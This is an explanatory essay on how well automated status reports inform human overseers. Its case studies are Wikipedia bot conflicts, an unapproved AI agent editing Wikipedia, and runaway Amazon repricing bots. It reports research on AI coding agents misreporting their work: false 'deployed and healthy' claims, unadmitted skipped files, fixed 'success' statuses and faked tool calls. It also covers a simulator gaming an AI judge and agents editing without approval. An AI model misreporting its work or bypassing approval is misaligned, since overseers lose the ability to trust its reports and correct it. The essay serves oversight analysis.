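# When machines write the reports and machines read them: what human overseers can still learn

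## What a report tells the person who reads it

A growing share of the messages organisations use to track their work passes from one program to another. Help desks answer automatic tickets with automatic replies, bank programs sort alerts raised by other programs, and AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks with little supervision) report to other agents. People are still responsible for the work, but they often see only what the receiving software passes on.

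Suppose a coding agent has to repair a fault in a web service. It writes and submits a fix, then reports that the service is "deployed and healthy". Another agent, which hands out tasks and collects results, finds the expected words in the report and marks the task as done. A light on the manager's screen turns green, although no person has looked at the service.

The coding agent in this picture comes from a real session described in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The agent pushed a fix and then reported production "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it came from an older version of the code. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. The team also sampled 435 work reports from real sessions and found that 162 of them (37%) contained at least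 one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. That figure includes both serious and minor errors, so a miscounted to-do list counts as much as a fix that was never delivered.

### The parts of a reporting channel

A *reporting channel* carries messages about the state of some work from whoever does it to whoever is responsible for it. The channel is *automated at both ends* when software writes the message and other software is the first to read it and act on it. The *overseer*, here the manager, is the person or body whose job is to notice when something is wrong and who can step in. Most messages in such channels are *status reports*, which are routine updates on the work, sent whether or not anything is wrong. An *escalation* passes a decision or a problem up to someone with more authority.

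A *trace* is a record that an action leaves behind, such as an edit, a trade or a log entry, as distinct from a statement about the action. The version number in the deployment log was a trace, and "deployed and healthy" was a statement. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, includes a case in which the trace was a file. It paraphrases a user who found that one of 15 files "had not actually been updated", although the agent had reported otherwise. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on false completion reports, formalizes the distinction with two yes-or-no judgments about the same task: whether the execution record supports the view that the agent completed it, and whether the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. The report is faithful when the two judgments match, so an honest report of failure counts as faithful, but the deployment report above does not.

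### How far one message should move an estimate

The *informational value* of a message depends on how much it should change the overseer's estimate of the true state, and on whether that change could alter a decision. Bayes' rule answers the first part. It starts from the *base rate*, which is how often the thing being watched for occurs at all, and multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the message is when something is wrong than when nothing is:

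odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio

Suppose 20 of 1,000 jobs are faulty, a base rate of 2%, or odds of 1:49. A reporter flags 90% of the faulty jobs and 5% of the sound ones, which makes 18 correct flags and 49 false alarms, so 27% of the 67 flags are right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 90/5, or 18, so a flag raises the odds that a job is faulty from 1:49 to 18:49.

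The figure is lower than people new to this calculation tend to expect from a reporter that catches nine faults in ten. Faults have such a low base rate that a 5% error rate among sound jobs produces most of the flags. The reporter is still very useful, partly because a job it doesn't flag is much less likely to be faulty. Only two of the 933 unflagged jobs are faulty, or about 0.2%, compared with 2% of all jobs.

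Suppose that the receiving software sends every flagged job back, and that developers or an automatic training process adjust the reporter until more of its reports go through. The tuned reporter flags only 10% of faulty jobs and 2% of sound ones. It raises about 22 flags per 1,000 jobs, and about 9% of them are correct. When it doesn't flag a job, the chance of a fault is about 1.8%, almost the same as before any report arrived. An overseer who sees far fewer warnings may well conclude that the work has improved, even though the number of faults has not changed.

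The numbers are invented, but the drift has a precedent. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a system that simulates the environments agents act in. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

In real reports, silence about gaps can be almost as uninformative as the tuned reporter's. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files, then checked the recorded tool calls to see which files the agents had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file unopened, even though seeing a single line of a file counted as opening it. Only 152 of those 774 reports admitted the gap. If agents that opened every file never admit to a gap, 988 reports contain no admission, and 622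 of those (63%) describe incomplete reviews. An admission then shows that a review was incomplete, while the absence of one only lowers the estimated chance of an incomplete review from 68% to 63%. The team built the tasks to demand thorough reading, so the 68% should not be applied to agents' work in general. Silence is weak evidence because of the low admission rate, about one in five, and not because of the 68%.

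The extreme case is a message that never varies. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined older agents working on simulated personal apps, where each agent could write "success" or "fail" to a database when it finished. Two agent designs wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", whatever the outcome. Another 2,078 runs of the same designs stopped without writing any status. The only useful information an overseer could get from the status was therefore whether the agent had written one.

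Base rates also matter when comparing monitors. Advani tested a simple classifier based on word frequencies against language models that judged whether an agent had really succeeded. With a tenth of cases flagged for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the strongest judge caught 13%. These rates are not directly comparable, because false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's cases and about 45% of the judge's. These base rates follow from multiplying the flag rate by the share of flags that were right (50% for the classifier, 58% for the judge) and dividing by the share of false successes caught. At a 45% base rate, even a perfect judge flagging one case in ten would have caught only about 22%. The classifier still did better on a measure that does not depend on the base rate, the chance of ranking a random false success as more suspicious than a random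 true one. It scored 0.83 on new tasks, against 0.64 for the best judge and 0.5 for guessing.

### What a reporter conveys on average

Bayes' rule deals with one message at a time. To rate a reporter as a whole, one can average over everything it might send, and *mutual information* does this. The measure belongs to the theory that Claude Shannon founded with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1948. Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, describe it as the reduction in uncertainty about one thing that comes from knowing another. With X for the true state and Y for the report,

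I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

H(X) is the uncertainty before the report, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after it, both in bits. A bit is roughly the uncertainty removed by the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question.

For a job with a 2% chance of a fault, H(X) is only 0.141 bits, because "sound" is nearly always the right guess. The original reporter reduces the uncertainty to 0.077 bits, so its mutual information with the true state is about 0.065 bits per job. The tuned reporter leaves 0.139 bits and conveys about 0.002. If jobs fail independently, someone with no reports would need about 141 well-chosen yes-or-no questions to find out which of 1,000 jobs are faulty. They would need about 77 with the original reporter's messages and 139 with the tuned reporter's.

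| | Original reporter | Tuned reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per 1,000 jobs | 67 | about 22 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 9% |
| Chance of a fault after silence | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 18 | 5 |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| Mutual information per job | 0.065 bits | 0.002 bits |

Bits do not measure importance. In his introduction to Shannon's theory, Warren Weaver warns that information in Shannon's sense "must not be confused with meaning", and Shannon's formula gives a fault in a payroll run the same weight as a misspelt heading.

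### Summaries and second opinions

Overseers seldom read the reports themselves. Another program condenses them, ranks them or turns them into a coloured light, and it is tempting to hope that a clever enough program could recover what a poor reporter left out. The *data-processing inequality* rules this out. If a summary Z depends on the report Y and on nothing else, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Latham and Roudi give a short proof. Knowing both the report and the summary never leaves more uncertainty about the state than knowing the summary alone. The summary adds nothing for someone who already has the report, so the summary alone leaves at least as much uncertainty as the report does. For the tuned reporter, this means that no digest of its 1,000 messages can contain more than about 2.3 bits about which jobs are faulty, however good the model that writes it.

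The limit holds only if the summary depends on the report alone. It does not apply to a summarising program that opens the deployment log and compares version numbers, because that program has its own access to the state. The inequality also applies to the information a message contains, not to how much of it a busy person takes in. A manager with ten minutes cannot read 1,000 reports, and a good summary may leave that manager much better informed than the full set would, but it cannot add information about the state that the reports lack.

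Second opinions raise a similar problem. Suppose a checker as accurate as the original reporter examines every job itself, and their mistakes are independent. When both flag a job, their likelihood ratios multiply to 18 × 18 = 324, and the chance of a fault rises to 87%. If the checker repeats the reporter's flag instead, the chance stays at 27%, even though the screen shows two flags. If it copies the reporter in four cases out of five and examines the job itself in the fifth, two flags raise the chance of a fault to only about 31%.

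The problem is worse when each system reads the other's reports. The checker approves a job because the reporter reported success, and the reporter then takes the approval as confirmation and repeats its claim more confidently. Because their agreement comes from this exchange, they agree almost as often on faulty jobs as on sound ones, and their two reports together are little more evidence than one.

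Even systems that never see each other's output can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so among accurate models and models from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that on one leaderboard, two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would give 33%. Switching to a checker from another company therefore probably helps, but it adds less evidence than multiplying the likelihood ratios would imply.

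### Information that changes no decision

A message can be informative and still have no value to the person who receives it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) distinguishes the value of a signal for one fixed decision from rankings of signals that hold for all decisions, and from measures of a signal's content, such as mutual information. The difference appears once the 1,000 jobs have costs.

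Suppose an inspection takes one hour and finds any fault, and a missed fault wastes ten hours. Without reports, inspecting a job saves 0.2 hours on average (2% of ten), which is less than the hour it takes, so the overseer inspects nothing and loses 200 hours to the 20 faults. A flag from the original reporter raises the expected saving to 2.7 hours, so the overseer inspects the 67 flagged jobs, misses two faults and loses 87 hours in all. Those reports therefore save 113 hours. A flag from the tuned reporter more than quadruples the chance of a fault, but the expected saving is only 0.93 hours, so it still makes sense for the overseer to inspect nothing.

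The result depends on how many hours are lost when a fault is missed. If the loss is 100 hours, an overseer without reports inspects every job, and the tuned reporter's silence is no reason to skip any of them. Its messages change what a sensible overseer does only when the loss is between about 11 and 54 hours. For the original reporter, the range is about 4 to 466 hours.

The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for everybody, however much they mind each kind of mistake. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) defines one experiment as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any level of risk attainable with the other is attainable with it too. By a theorem that grew out of this work, stated compactly in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026), one source is more informative than another exactly when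 the worse source is a *garbling* of the better one, meaning that somebody could produce the worse source's messages by adding noise to the better one's, without looking at the world again.

The tuned reporter is a garbling of the original. Keeping a random 11% or so of the original's flags, and adding flags at random to about 1.5% of the jobs it didn't flag, would produce the tuned reporter's rates of 10% for faulty jobs and 2% for sound ones. No overseer therefore has reason to prefer the tuned reporter for its information.

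Many pairs of reporters have no such ranking. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that with only two states, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, here missed faults and false alarms. A reporter that misses fewer faults but raises more false alarms may suit one overseer and not another. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) makes the related point that the value of information depends on how much of it bears on the decision at hand, not just on how much there is.

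A channel can therefore fail an overseer in two ways. It can carry no information, like the "success" entries in Advani's data, from which even an attentive reader could learn nothing. It can also carry an accurate escalation that leads to no decision, because a program closes it before anyone sees it or because it reaches somebody without the authority to act. Fixing the second failure requires changing who reads the message, when, and with what power to respond, rather than improving the sender.

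### Four questions for any channel

An overseer, or an investigator looking back at a failure, can put the same four questions to any reporting channel.

1. Does the message vary with the true state? If it is as likely to appear when things are wrong as when they are right, its likelihood ratio is one and it should move nobody's estimate. The same test applies to silence.

2. Is the sender reacting to the receiver's own output? In a *feedback loop*, where each system's output becomes the other's input, a run of messages may reflect the exchange between the systems more than the work. A sender can also adapt slowly, over many rounds of acceptance and rejection, as the tuned reporter did.

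3. Does anyone's decision depend on the message? A convincing answer names the person, the choice open to that person and roughly how high the chance of trouble must be before the choice changes.

4. Can the message be compared with something outside the channel? An *independent check* is a look at the true state that does not pass through the reporting channel. Traces often serve, but not if the sender can write them too: Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which at least 96 of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Without some such check nobody can fill in the percentages that Bayes' rule needs, and the question of whether the message varies with the true state has no answer either.

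## Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia keeps a public record of each page's successive versions and the account behind each change, so outsiders can compare a bot's description of its work with the work itself. This makes Wikipedia a good first case. Two research teams used this record to study many of the same bot edits and disagreed about what most of them meant.

A Wikipedia *bot* is a program that edits pages without a person deciding on each change. It has its own account, usually with "bot" in the name. Bots repair links, remove vandalism, check spelling and greet newcomers. A *revert* undoes someone else's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page, which leaves a trace of the action. An *edit summary* is a short statement that an editor can attach to a change, in effect a one-line status report, and other editors see it in the page's history.

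### How a bot gets approval

Wikipedia's bot policy applies to the English edition, and other editions can write their own. Under the version in force in May 2024, a developer who wants to run a bot files a public request describing the task, and any editor may comment. A committee of volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, typically allows a short, monitored trial and then approves or declines the request. Approval covers only that task, and a completely new one usually needs another request. The developer has to show that the bot is harmless and useful, that the community wants the task done, and that the bot's edit summaries are informative.

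The operator stays responsible for the bot and must repair any damage it does. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can block a bot that malfunctions. Unless the group agrees otherwise, a bot should make no more than about twenty edits a minute.

Approved bots also normally receive a "bot" flag, which hides their edits from the recent changes feed by default. This spares volunteers from looking through many routine edits, but fewer people check each one. This lower scrutiny is one of the reasons stated in the policy for its strict approval requirements.

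### Ten years of reverts

*Even good bots fight* (2017), by Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, examines whether well-meaning bots get in each other's way. The team took the edits from 13 language editions of Wikipedia over its first ten years, 2001 to 2010, and computed a short fingerprint of the full text of each version of each article. A repeated fingerprint meant that someone had restored an old version, so the team could find reverts in any language without reading the text. They identified 1,549 bots, linked each to its owner, and counted who had reverted whom.

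Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots built to help Wikipedia often undo each other's work, in "sterile 'fights'" that sometimes last for years. Over the ten years they studied, a bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a human editor reverted other humans 3 times. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, whereas the gaps between humans' reverts clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. The proportion of bot pairs that had reverted each other did not fall over time, which the researchers took as a sign that owners had not become quicker at spotting clashes. They thought the likely cause of the conflicts was that volunteers create and run bots individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other owners.

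As the team pointed out, the gap between 105 and 3 is less dramatic than it looks, because bots edit far more than people do and reverts make up a smaller share of bots' edits. Most of the apparent disagreement came from bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikidata, a shared database, took over those links in 2013, and the team believed the conflict it had measured had since stopped.

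A larger problem is how the 2017 study measured conflict. Repeated reverts are a good sign of a quarrel between human editors, and earlier researchers had checked this against disputes that Wikipedians had labelled by hand. The 2017 study interpreted repeated reverts between bots the same way.

### The same edits with their summaries

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, asked how many of these reverts were actually conflicts. Both had been volunteer editors for more than ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, so they knew the subject unusually well but also had some stake in the answer. They published their code and data, which lets sceptics rerun the analysis.

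They built a new dataset covering seven language editions up to the end of 2016. It contained 924,945 reverts of one bot by another, 561,936 of them in articles. Two simple measurements fit poorly with the idea that the bots were fighting. The median age of an edit when it was reverted in articles was 62 days, and 138 days on the English edition. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that page.

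The second figure seems to contradict the earlier finding that bots reciprocate reverts more than people do, probably because the two studies counted differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted reverts by pair of bots, while Geiger and Halfaker counted them by page. Over several years, two bots with the same task will undo each other's edits on different articles. When counted as a pair, they appear to be retaliating, even if neither ever responds to the other.

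The two researchers sorted the reverts by their edit summaries to find out what the bots had been doing. They wrote more than 60 search patterns for phrases that particular kinds of bot leave. Since a summary is only what a developer programmed the bot to write, they also inspected the actual changes in random samples from each category. The results for English articles were as follows.

| What the reverting bot was doing | Share of bot-bot reverts |
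|---|---|
| Maintaining links between language editions | 49% |
| Repairing redirects | 45% |
| Updating notices, categories and other routine work | 2.6% |
| Taking part in a conflict the researchers had identified | 1.4% |
| Unclear: no pattern matched | 1.1% |
| Unclear: the summary contained the word "revert" | 0.4% |

The largest event in the data took place over 20 days in March 2013, when a program called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia. Addbot was removing language links that Wikidata had just made redundant, though a simple count of reverts would make this the worst bot war on record. Its operator had asked for permission in February, the approvals group had agreed within two days, and a public page showed where the bot would run next.

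Across all seven editions, Geiger and Halfaker could not rule out conflict in 3.5% of the reverts in articles, so they set the upper limit for conflict at 4%. Their narrower estimate is about 0.5%. It covers the 3,007 reverts that remained after they kept only those made within 180 days, between bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page, and then removed the routine categories.

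The narrow estimate may be too low because, on the English edition, the filter for speed and repetition kept only 1,722 of the roughly 3,400 reverts the researchers had already classed as part of known conflicts. The filter also kept many harmless reverts. The researchers' counts add up to 30,642 quick, repeated reverts, and about nine in ten of them belonged to routine categories. Timing and repetition therefore narrow the search, but someone still has to find out what the edits were for.

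### An article that changed its name

A page about relations between Japan and the United States shows how cooperation between bots can produce the same data as conflict. In media interviews, the first team had used the two bots involved, Xqbot and DarknessBot, as an example of conflict. Geiger and Halfaker traced the bots' edits to a disagreement about a dash.

The article was originally titled "Japan-United States relations", with a hyphen. In July 2008 a human editor followed the style guide and moved it to a title with a longer dash. The old title became a *redirect*, a page that only forwards readers to another page. In February 2009 a second editor moved the article again, to a title with spaces around the dash. The hyphen page now forwarded readers to the first dash title, which forwarded them to the second. Wikipedians call this a double redirect and run bots to remove it. Less than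 five hours after the second move, Xqbot pointed the hyphen page straight to the newest title.

Seven months later, a third editor moved the article back to the title without spaces, citing the style guide, whose advice had apparently changed. The hyphen page again pointed to an outdated title, and DarknessBot found and corrected the link.

DarknessBot's correction restored the exact text the hyphen page had before Xqbot's edit, so a fingerprint test counts it as one bot reverting another. Within minutes, DarknessBot made 24 more such edits on other pages that redirected to the same article. Both bots ran the same published code, and the pages would have ended up the same if they had swapped turns. Only the human editors might have disagreed, and even they may have been following different versions of the style guide.

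An overseer looking for clashing bots would therefore learn little from a single revert. By the researchers' estimates, someone who opened bot-bot reverts at random would look at about 25 to 200 for each one that belonged to a real conflict.

### Bots that did work against each other

The real conflicts were few, but they had different causes. In one, Mathbot maintained alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and it wrote each link in a long form that gave the article's name twice. FrescoBot's job included shortening such links. It did so every month or two, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012, through 41 reverts, before someone noticed and raised it on a discussion page. The bots' developers did not disagree about how links should look, and a change to the code ended the reverts.

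The delay is understandable, because both forms of the link look the same to a reader, so nobody browsing the lists had a reason to complain. An overseer who read the bots' summaries would have correctly concluded that both programs were doing their assigned work. Neither bot's reports covered the fault, which came from the two bots working in combination.

In another case, people gave two bots incompatible instructions. In August 2009 Wikipedians decided that articles about Super Nintendo games should belong in a category that used the longer form of the console's name. An administrator told Cydebot to move them there but forgot to remove an old redirect from the longer name to the shorter one. RussBot followed the redirect and moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer, who watched the bot closely, found the cause, removed the redirect and suggested a safeguard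 to Cydebot's developer.

Mathbot was also involved in a dispute that a bug fix could not settle. Mathematics editors wanted its lists to include redirects and disambiguation pages, which list the possible meanings of a title. Other editors' bots replaced those links because the general guidelines discourage them. Dozens of people argued about this over two months, writing 17,500 words. They compromised by having Mathbot follow the guidelines in the public lists and keep fuller lists in a separate workspace. In this case the reverts did reflect a disagreement between people about what the bots should do.

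#### A deletion labelled as a rescue

The most intense conflict in the data, and the one that matters most to people who rely on automatic reports, took place in July 2016. CyberBot II had approval to find references with dead links and add links to copies saved at the Internet Archive, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which had approval to fix broken references, restored the text, and CyberBot II removed it again. This produced 41 reverts in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. Across 15 pages, the two bots reverted each other 396 times.

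Throughout, CyberBot II attached the summary "Rescuing 1 sources" to edits that were deleting parts of sources. Its developer had written the summary in advance to describe what the bot was supposed to do, and the program never checked it against the actual edit. The summary met the policy's requirement to be informative, but it gave no evidence about whether the bot was working, because it was the same whether an edit saved a reference or damaged one. AI agents that report unfinished work as complete raise a similar problem, though a fixed phrase in a script is much easier to trace to its cause.

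The loop between the bots made the record even more misleading. Each time AnomieBOT repaired a reference, CyberBot II had something to "rescue" again, so CyberBot II's contribution list showed more apparent successes the longer the fault lasted. AnomieBOT's edits were better evidence because it examined the article's text instead of relying on CyberBot II's summary. Repeated repairs to the same reference are a strong sign that something keeps breaking it. If AnomieBOT had stopped and notified its operator after, for example, three such repairs, someone would probably have found the fault within a day.

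Several Wikipedians noticed and told CyberBot II's developer, who quickly switched it off, fixed the bug, restarted the bot and posted an explanation. It probably helped that the damage was visible and frequent. The worst-affected page had about ten reverts a day, a number that Mathbot and FrescoBot took more than two years to reach.

#### What approval could and could not prevent

CyberBot II and AnomieBOT clashed even though both had passed the approval process. The process covers one task at a time. A trial can show that a bot does what its developer intends on a sample of pages, but it can't reveal a bug that appears later and may miss a conflict with another bot that visits the same page once a month.

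Approval was more useful after something had gone wrong. Because of it, each bot account had a known task and a reachable operator, so a volunteer who saw strange edits knew what the bot should have been doing and whom to ask. An operator who ignored complaints risked losing permission to run the bot. In every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedians had already found and resolved the problem.

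That record is encouraging, but the study has two limits. The researchers counted only reverts that restored an earlier version exactly, so they would have missed bots that partly undid each other's edits. They also knew the English edition much better than the other six, and said they had probably overlooked conflicts in those.

### The vandalism queue

Outside its articles, English Wikipedia has a page where editors ask administrators to deal with suspected vandals. Programs write and clear messages there all day, and people still get what they need from them. Requests come from people and from bots such as ClueBot NG, which reverts vandalism and, in egregious cases, reports the account responsible. An administrator reads the request and decides what to do, and then other bots, the HBC AIV Helperbots, remove it from the page.

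Each removal undoes an addition, and Geiger and Halfaker counted 54,946 bot-bot reverts on the vandalism page, about 6% of the total in their data. Similar queues for unsuitable usernames and suspected copyright violations had another 18,918 and 3,659. A researcher who measured conflict by counting reverts would rank the vandalism page among the most contested places on Wikipedia.

Software both files and closes the requests, but the closing program waits for an administrator's decision, which largely explains why the queue works. The four questions from the previous section help explain the rest. ClueBot NG files a request when it has found and reverted what looks like serious vandalism, so its requests vary with what happens on Wikipedia. The helper bots respond to what the administrator has done, and nothing they do prompts ClueBot NG to file more or fewer requests. The administrator has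 a definite decision to make about a particular account, and can judge the suspect edits directly in the public page history instead of relying on the bot's report.

The automation saves people work at the two steps that need little judgement. ClueBot NG checks far more edits than volunteers could read, and the helper bots keep handled requests from burying new ones. A person still handles the step between them, where a mistake could shut out an innocent newcomer.

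An auditor can't see any of this in the number of reverts. If the helper bots cleared requests that no administrator had read, the count could still be 54,946. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor would have to look for the administrators' decisions, for instance by sampling cleared requests and checking what happened to each account.

The count also doesn't show how many requests were right. The bot policy generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that require human judgement, but it allows exceptions where the community accepts the risk, such as vandalism removal with an agreed rate of false positives. Those errors do harm. Geiger and Halfaker point to earlier research on newcomers whose first contributions to Wikipedia were removed by an anti-vandalism bot.

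### AI agents that nobody approved

Everything so far depends on knowing which accounts are bots and what they are for. AI agents have begun to edit Wikipedia without disclosing either. In the first week of March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist wrote several new articles, mostly on AI safety and forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the volunteers who review new articles recognised the prose as machine-written and flagged it on 6 March. The account disclosed only after that that it was an agent running on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. An editor blocked it for running an unapproved bot.

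The Wikipedian, a newsletter, concludes that nothing in Wikipedia's existing framework could catch an agent that edits at a human pace. The bot policy did cover this agent, since it requires approval for automated edits at any speed, but the volunteers had no way to notice the violation. A conventional bot that runs without permission tends to be noticed because its edits are fast and alike. This agent wrote one plausible article at a time, and reviewers caught it by reading the articles.

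The block was also harder to get around than another method editors tried. One editor had posted a string of characters meant to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent went silent. A second attempt about a week later had no effect, and there was evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. Wikipedia itself enforced the block, so the operator could not lift it by changing the code.

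While blocked, the agent could still write on its own discussion page. It posted a complaint there about the conduct of the editor who had used the string, and asked other editors to take the matter to a formal noticeboard. The complaint had the form of an escalation, and people read it, but they could not easily tell whose grievance it was. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that the agent's operator later admitted that he "might have suggested" that it write about its experience on Wikipedia. Editors responded to the complaint by also revoking the account's access to the discussion page.

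On 20 March 2026 English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text, except to copy-edit one's own writing or help with translation. The previous guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the change, had agents in mind as well as people, and warned that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". In June Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said the encyclopedia did not trust AI enough to give it a direct role in editing articles, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*.

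Volunteers' time is the scarce resource here. The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate, and onboard newcomers* describes the Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy, which prioritizes tools that help editors check material over tools that create it. According to the strategy, putting creation first would overwhelm the people who have to review the new content.

A ban still depends on someone detecting the edits. On 5 October 2026 the Foundation announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that the agents ignored the rules on disclosure and approval, and that some of their edits appeared to be attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. According to the Foundation's statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026),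 the edits were not on pages that general readers see. They left traces like any other edits, and the Foundation published a list of them. But it had searched for them only after reports of AI agents breaking into other organisations' websites, and it was troubled by how much work the search took.

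## Pricing programs that react to each other's prices

In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 textbook on how fruit flies develop. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen first took this for a joke, but when he looked again the next day, both new copies were priced at nearly $2.8 million (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

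Eisen kept watching and worked out the rule behind each price. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and would rely on its better ratings to attract a buyer, then buy the book from profnath, so its price had to leave room for a profit.

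### How two sensible rules reached $23 million

Call bordeebook's price P. Profnath's program moves to 0.9983P, and bordeebook's program then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × P, or about 1.2684P. After n rounds,

price = starting price × 1.2684ⁿ

The price therefore grew by about 27% in each daily round and doubled every 2.9 rounds (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.2684). Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports that the more expensive copy cost $2,198,177.95 when the laboratory first saw it. Ten rounds of growth would raise that to about $23.7 million, which closely matches the peak price of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) dates Eisen's observations from 8 to 18 April, which is long enough for ten daily rounds.

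Nobody recorded how the climb began. If we assume bordeebook's price started at about $135, it needed roughly 51 rounds to reach the peak. At one round a day, the two programs would have been raising each other's prices since late February. Halving or doubling the assumed starting price changes this estimate by only three days.

Prices spiral upwards whenever the product of the two factors is above 1. If one seller charges 0.9983 times its rival's price, the rival needs a mark-up of only just over 0.17% or so to cause a spiral. Two programs that both charged 0.9983 times the other's price would halve their prices in about 204 rounds, unless one reached a minimum price first. The fault lay in how the two sellers' rules combined, as with Mathbot and FrescoBot on Wikipedia, and neither seller could have found it by inspecting its own rule.

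### Why the absurd price was useful

A shopper can normally learn something from a price. Sellers have to cover their costs and find a buyer, so an expensive copy of an out-of-print textbook suggests that copies are scarce and that somebody wants them. Neither rule here took any account of costs, sales or the number of copies left. The price depended only on where it had started and how many rounds had passed, so the most that anyone could have worked out from it was how long the programs had been running unattended. (Trading volume misled a selling program in a similar way in the stock market crash of 6 May 2010.)

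A working market in old textbooks would almost never produce a price of $1.7 million, so the price was very strong evidence of a fault. Shoppers could also compare it with the used copies on the same page, which were priced outside the loop. Even so, the sellers, which had received about 8,000 and 125,000 ratings in the previous year, did not react until 19 April. Profnath's price then fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. That is again 1.27059 times profnath's price, which suggests that bordeebook's rule was still running and that profnath made the correction.

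Eisen points out that neither program had a sanity check. A price ceiling would have been sensible, but it would also have hidden the loop. With a ceiling of $200 and a starting price of $135, bordeebook's price would have reached the ceiling on the second round and stayed there, with profnath's 34 cents below. A shopper would have seen two established sellers apparently agreeing that a rare textbook was worth about $200, although each program was basing its price on the other's.

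Many prices come from similar loops. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that third-party software lets Amazon sellers set rules such as always charging $1 less than their rivals. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites earlier research that found repricing programs widespread on Amazon, which implies that much of the competition there is between bots. Few of these loops push prices into the millions. Competition authorities worry more about programs that settle on ordinary-looking prices that are too high.

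### How sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

Economists study this with a *repeated pricing game*. In the version that most of the studies below use, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. In each round, both set a price at the same time, and customers buy from one of them or buy nothing. The *competitive price*, about 1.47 here, is the one at which neither seller could earn more in that round by changing only its own price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, the *monopoly price*. In *tacit collusion*, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, because each stands to lose if a price cut leads its rival to cut too.

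Whether holding the high price pays depends on how much a seller values future profits. Let H be its profit per round while everyone charges the high price, D its profit in the round when it undercuts the others, and C its profit once everybody has fallen back to the competitive price for good. Let δ be the value it places on next round's profit relative to this round's. Holding pays if

H/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δC/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ (D − H)/(D − C)

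*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this condition to predict when collusion should break down. In the four-seller market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), each seller earns 0.20 at the monopoly price and 0.08 at the competitive price, while a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34. Putting these profits into the condition gives a threshold of (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. A seller that reprices daily has hardly any reason to value tomorrow's profit at less than 54% of today's, so fast repricing makes the condition easy to meet.

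The threshold rises if rivals often miss price cuts. Under Keppo and colleagues' extension of the formula, the threshold in Lee's market rises to about 0.70 if rivals notice only half of all cuts. Public prices help shoppers compare offers, but they also help sellers detect and punish discounts.

The formula shows only that collusion can last once it exists. It doesn't show that programs will arrive at it.

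### Learning programs and petrol stations

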